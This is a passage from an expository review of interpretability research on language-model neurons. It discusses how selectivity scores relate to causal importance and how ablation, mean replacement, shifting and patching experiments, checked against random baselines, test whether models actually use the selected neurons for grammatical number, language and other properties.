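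Arora and colleagues also point out that autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, sometimes split one concept into several latents, and need extra training for every model or checkpoint. But they chose their neurons by estimating each one's influence on the model's output, and choosing by selectivity score might not give the same set. A small set of neurons can also control a behaviour without each neuron having a clear meaning. When they studied how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they identified 257 neurons, then hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

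*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that most neurons mix several concepts. Its method searches near a neuron's weights for directions that each favour or suppress a small group of words. A language model then described each direction and wrote examples that fit the description. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of the descriptions produced examples that activated the neuron more than neutral text did, compared with at most 49% for autoencoder features and 25% by chance. If one neuron contains several such directions, a single score for it averages over different concepts.

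The method uses no labels, so it can't memorise which words are plural. But optimisation still finds each direction by adjusting as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions. Avrahamy and colleagues have to penalise directions that stray too far from the neuron, because the search could otherwise settle on a vocabulary pattern unrelated to the neuron. They also exclude rare tokens that would attract the search. The readout may therefore contribute to the results here too, so learned directions need their own null and untrained reference to measure how much.

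Wilam doesn't argue that either neurons or learned features are the better unit. A neuron score requires fewer fitted parameters but is less sensitive to distributed codes. The 400 weak neurons show how this tradeoff depends on the amount of data. Suppose a researcher doesn't know that the neurons are equally informative and weights each one by the difference between its averages for the two classes, as mass-mean probing does. With 50 nouns per class, the weights are mostly noise, and the weighted sum has an ROC area of about 0.74 on new nouns. With 500 per class, it reaches about 0.88, close to the limit of 0.92. The best single neuron stays at 0.53 however many nouns the researcher collects.

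## Testing whether the model uses the selected neurons

A model can encode number in single neurons without using those neurons, so claim (e) needs its own test. A selectivity score can't provide one because it measures only a neuron's activations, which depend on its inputs. The neuron's effect on the output depends on how later layers use those activations.

Suppose neuron A, which averages 0.5 on plural nouns and 0 on singular ones, feeds directly into the choice between "are" and "is". The model multiplies A's activation by a weight and adds the result to the score for "are". With a weight of 4, a plural noun adds 2 to that score on average, which multiplies the odds of "are" by about 7. If the weight is 0, A has no effect, even though its standardised difference is 5 in both cases.

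A model can also use a neuron that isn't selective. If the next layer subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, as in the earlier example of shared noise, removing neuron 2 would leave the model right on only two of the four inputs, which is no better than guessing. To find out what a model uses, a researcher has to change the neurons and see how the output changes.

### Ways to change a neuron

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets the chosen neurons' activations to 0. Lakretz and colleagues used ablation to identify the grammatical-number units in their LSTM. Zeroing an MLP unit stops it from adding anything to the model's running state, but zeroing a dimension of a layer's output erases everything that earlier layers added there.

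Setting a neuron to zero can push it far outside its usual range. If a neuron averages 10.5 on plural nouns and 10 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then zero is 100 standard deviations below its singular average. Later layers may never have received such a value in training, so the model could fail for that reason rather than because it lost information about number.

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over all inputs, which is 10.25 if singular and plural nouns are equally common. This removes the difference between the two but keeps the activation close to its usual range. However, 10.25 is 2.5 standard deviations from both the singular and plural averages, so a neuron this selective would rarely output it.

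A researcher can also shift the activations towards the other class. Subtracting 0.5 from this neuron's activations on plural nouns makes them look like its activations on singular nouns. Shifting gives a more specific prediction than ablation, because the model should choose "is" where it chose "are" rather than just make more mistakes. Patching is similar but copies the activation from a matching sentence, so the value is one the neuron really outputs. As Wilam points out, patching works on one prompt at a time, so the researcher has to repeat it over many pairs to draw conclusions about a population of inputs.

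All these interventions need a comparison with random neurons, since changing any 1% of a model may do some harm. The random set should have the same number of neurons, in the same layers. For example, Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and found that units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement cluster in the final layers. Few later layers remain to correct damage there, so random units from the whole model aren't a fair comparison. The random neurons should also have activations of similar size, because zeroing a neuron that usually outputs 20 changes far more than zeroing one that usually outputs 0.1.

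The researcher should also test abilities that removing the neurons shouldn't affect much. For example, removing neurons selected for grammatical number should harm agreement much more than the choice of tense. If it harms everything about equally, the neurons may be important without having any special connection to number.

### Zeroing and shifting the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing with shifting in multilingual BERT. The model received whole sentences with no words hidden, so it would normally reproduce each word. They changed the activations at every word that has a given property, such as gender or tense. They counted an output as a success if it kept the base word but changed the property. For tense, "makes" should become "made", so "make" and "prepared" would count as failures.

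Zeroing neurons rarely had the intended effect. In most configurations, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. When errors appeared, few were of the intended kind. The model tended to output common words such as "and", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and in some configurations zeroing the neurons ranked worst worked better than zeroing those ranked best.

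For shifting, they used the formula

new activation = old activation + c × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

where c is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the outputs, and 37% of all outputs were the correct word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the outputs, and none in the intended way. Someone who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that the model doesn't use these neurons.

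The table gives the success rates for number and tense in layer 12 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian probe's ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
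| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

In most configurations, Probeless had the highest success rate and needed the fewest neurons. The Gaussian probe's ranking usually did worst, although the probe itself had often been the most accurate classifier. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but isn't identical to it.

Changing the Probeless neurons also affected other properties. In the Spanish gender example, 12% of the outputs were wrong in some way other than gender alone, and such unintended errors were generally more common with Probeless than with the other rankings. Probeless's lead was also less clear in XLM-R, another multilingual model. For English tense in layer 7 of that model, changing the linear probe's neurons succeeded 34% of the time, compared with only 9% for the Probeless neurons.

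Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the shifting formula, which moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages. For a property with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the size of that same difference, so no other ranking moves the activations further for a given number of neurons. This advantage is partly fair, because with c = 1 the shift only reproduces the average change that the model itself makes between singular and plural. But the experiment can't distinguish neurons that change a lot from neurons that later layers are especially sensitive to. Scaling the shifts to the same total size for every ranking would distinguish them.

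A factor of 8 also pushes activations well beyond the other class's usual range. Neuron B from the earlier examples averages 3 on plural nouns and 1 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 4. Shifting a typical plural activation with c = 8 gives 3 − 16 = −13, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the singular average. Antverg and Belinkov tried factors from 1 to 12. Low factors produced few successes, while high ones produced more successes but also more errors of other kinds. Their results show that these neurons can control a word's form, but the model may rely on them less when its activations are left alone.

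English number, the running example here, is among the hardest properties to control. The best result was 17% in multilingual BERT and 22% in a BERT trained only on English. For Spanish number, a Spanish-only BERT reached 61% with just 30 neurons.

### Removing units from larger models

The studies that use localizers rely on ablation and report much larger effects than zeroing had in BERT. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the most language-selective units in ten models and tested them on three collections of language tasks, including BLiMP. Zeroing only the most selective 0.125% of units lowered scores with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units.

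They also prompted five of the models with "The quick brown fox". With 1% of the language units removed, Mistral produced a string of "fool" and "foolfool", and the other four also produced nonsense. With 1% of random units removed, four of the five still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth produced "3 jumped over the lazy lamb". The selected units clearly matter more than random ones. But a model that can no longer write a sentence will fail almost any test, so the result doesn't show that these units do anything as specific as grammar.

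Units selected for reasoning and for understanding other minds gave weaker results. If the reasoning units are specialised for reasoning, ablating them should harm performance on hard mathematics questions more than on easy ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found this pattern in three of ten models, and found specialised units for understanding other minds in four of the ten. In most of the models, the selected units had no special role, and only the ablation showed this.

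For each BLiMP phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs to select units, zeroed those units, and measured how often the model still preferred the acceptable sentence in the other half. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, while zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 1.68.

The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but between 3.92 and 5.54 in four others. In DeepSeek it was only 0.76, less than the average for random units. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop falls to 3.9.

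The advantage over random units also depends on how many units the researcher removes and what replaces their activations. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units removed | Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

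Removing a random 5% of units does so much damage that choosing them by selectivity adds little. A study that removed only 5% of units could report a drop of 15 points, and without a random baseline, readers could mistake that drop for strong evidence that the model uses the selected neurons.

For the mean ablation row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed a single average over all units in all layers and used it for every unit they removed. In five of the seven models, this average was close to zero, and the effects of the ablation were almost perfectly correlated with those of zeroing. In GPT-2, the average often wasn't close to zero, so units that normally output very different values all received the same unusual one. This may explain why the damage from ablating random units more than tripled. Computing a separate average for each unit would make a better test.

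### When selectivity and importance part

Across the 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.164 (p = 0.184) between the overlap of the units selected from two halves of the data and the damage from removing them. If selectivity were a good guide to which units the model uses, removing the most reliably selected sets should do the most damage. The correlation may be weakened by the narrow range of the overlaps, from 63% to 95%, and by phenomena on which the model was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. But units that respond reliably to a cue the model doesn't use to choose between the sentences would also weaken it.

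Wilam found a similar separation over the course of training. He tested 16 Python constructs at positions where the grammar allows only one next token, such as the colon after "try". For each construct, he zeroed the selected 5% of neurons and compared the rise in the model's loss with the average rise across 200 random sets of the same size. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a rise of 0.40 nats reduces that probability by about a third.

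| Training tokens | Median excess loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

At the first checkpoint, the profiles were already highly repeatable, but removing the selected neurons had little effect. The effect then grew, while the raw size of the response fell for most constructs in the wider study. A large, repeatable response can therefore exist before the model depends much on it. But the intervals are wide, and those for the last two checkpoints overlap almost entirely, so the later part of the increase is uncertain.

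Some cases were also much more extreme than the median. For "try", removing the selected neurons raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set did. The intact model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 92%, and a rise of that size would reduce it to less than 0.3%.

Wilam's selected neurons may also matter for Python as a whole. At least for the "for" loop, they are concentrated among neurons selected for many constructs, and random sets would contain fewer of these shared neurons. One could check this by removing the neurons selected for "try" and measuring the loss at positions that depend on other constructs.

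Morcos and colleagues had already cast doubt on the link between selectivity and importance by finding near-zero and negative correlations between them in image classifiers. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly by rewarding or penalising it during training. They could reduce it substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, but increasing it made the networks less accurate.

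Overall accuracy can understate the importance of a selective unit. Suppose a network recognises ten equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on ships from 90% to 50% but leaves the other nine classes unchanged. Overall accuracy falls by only 4 points. A less selective unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 6 points on every class would look more important, although it matters far less for ships. A unit can therefore have exactly the role its selectivity suggests even if removing it has little effect on overall accuracy, so a study of number neurons should separately measure whether the effects of removing a unit agree with its selectivity.

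The results from language models don't contradict those from vision, because the experiments tested different things. Kryvosheieva et al. and AlKhamissi et al. removed the most selective units as a group and compared the effect with that of removing random units. They found that the top group matters more, but this doesn't mean that importance rises steadily with the score. A researcher could test that by removing only the top 1% of units, then only the next 1%, and so on down the ranking, and plotting the damage against the score.

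### Effects on a probe and on the output

An intervention can change a probe's output much more than it changes the model's behavior. Harada and Hamada gave language models statements from the personality questionnaire and asked which of the five traits each one describes. To change the answer from extraversion to agreeableness, they set each agreeableness neuron to the 99th percentile of its activations on statements about agreeableness, and each extraversion neuron to the 1st percentile of its activations on statements about other traits.

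For some traits, the predictions of a probe trained on the model's activations switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers shifted by up to roughly 50%, often to a trait that was neither the original nor the intended one. The size of this shift depended heavily on the trait. Harada and Hamada call this a gap between control of representations and control of behaviour.

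Changing the selected neurons' activations can alter the probe's prediction more easily than the model's answer. Training made the probe sensitive to differences between the traits, and the researchers chose neurons that separate those same traits. The model's answer also depends on what the remaining layers do with the changed activations. Testing the neurons by checking whether a probe changes its prediction therefore reintroduces the original problem, because this shows how the readout uses the neurons rather than how the model does.

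Even the effect on the answers is hard to attribute to particular neurons because Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% of neurons in a layer or in the whole model. They also had only 60 statements, which they used both to select the neurons and to test the interventions. A fairer test would use new statements about the same traits and compare the results with those from setting a random 30% of neurons to their own extreme values.

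### Objections to ablation

One objection is that setting neurons to zero does damage because it gives the model activations it would never produce. Comparing with random neurons only partly addresses this, because the selected neurons' activations may be further from zero. Replacing activations with values in the normal range addresses it better. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaces the activation of each neuron selected for a language with that neuron's average on the other languages. Doing this to the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's loss by 1.47 nats on English Wikipedia text and 1.87 nats on a second English collection.

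Replacing activations with the other languages' average can still favour one selection method over another. The paper's method selects neurons whose activations differ clearly between languages, so this replacement tends to change them a lot, just as shifting does for Probeless neurons. Zeroing doesn't have this particular bias, and the paper reports that the competing methods did no worse with averages than with zeros.

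Redundancy causes the opposite problem, making ablation miss neurons that the model uses. Suppose two neurons each output 1 on plural nouns and 0 on singular ones, and the next layer chooses "are" if their sum is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. Ablating either neuron leaves a sum of 1 on plural nouns, so the model still chooses "are", and testing one neuron at a time would give both an importance of zero. Ablating both reduces the sum to 0, and the model chooses "is" every time.

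*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* assigned some neurons to Chinese alone and 232 jointly to Chinese and Japanese. Overwriting the first set raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01 nats, while overwriting the second raised it by 1.24. A researcher who had tested only the first set might have concluded that the model has no neurons it needs for Chinese.

The usual response to redundancy is to remove more neurons at once, but in the BLiMP results, removing random units causes nearly as much damage as removing selected ones once 5% of units are gone. Trying several set sizes and reporting the difference from random units at each is more informative. If the difference stays near zero, the model may not use the neurons, or other neurons may be able to do the same job. Shifting can help distinguish these cases because it pushes the output towards a wrong answer instead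 of only removing evidence for the right one. The 50 neurons for Spanish gender had a strong effect when shifted, even though the model did not need them.

The remaining objection is that ablation may damage the model in general. To address this, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* divides the average rise in loss on the target languages by the average rise on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was four to eight times as high for the paper's own method as for LAPE when both selected the same number of neurons. The ratio fell steadily as the selection grew to include less distinctive neurons.

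The same approach would work for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how much each set of units matters for its own phenomenon. Testing all 67 sets on all 67 phenomena would show whether the units for subject–verb agreement matter more for agreement than for unrelated rules. It would also help determine whether the units shared by different kinds of agreement have a common function, a question the researchers say requires further interventions.

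For broader abilities, this check can be impossible to do with tasks written in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task given in sentences, including reasoning tasks. Measuring how well it still predicts equations or computer code would partly avoid this problem, since the language units respond less to both.
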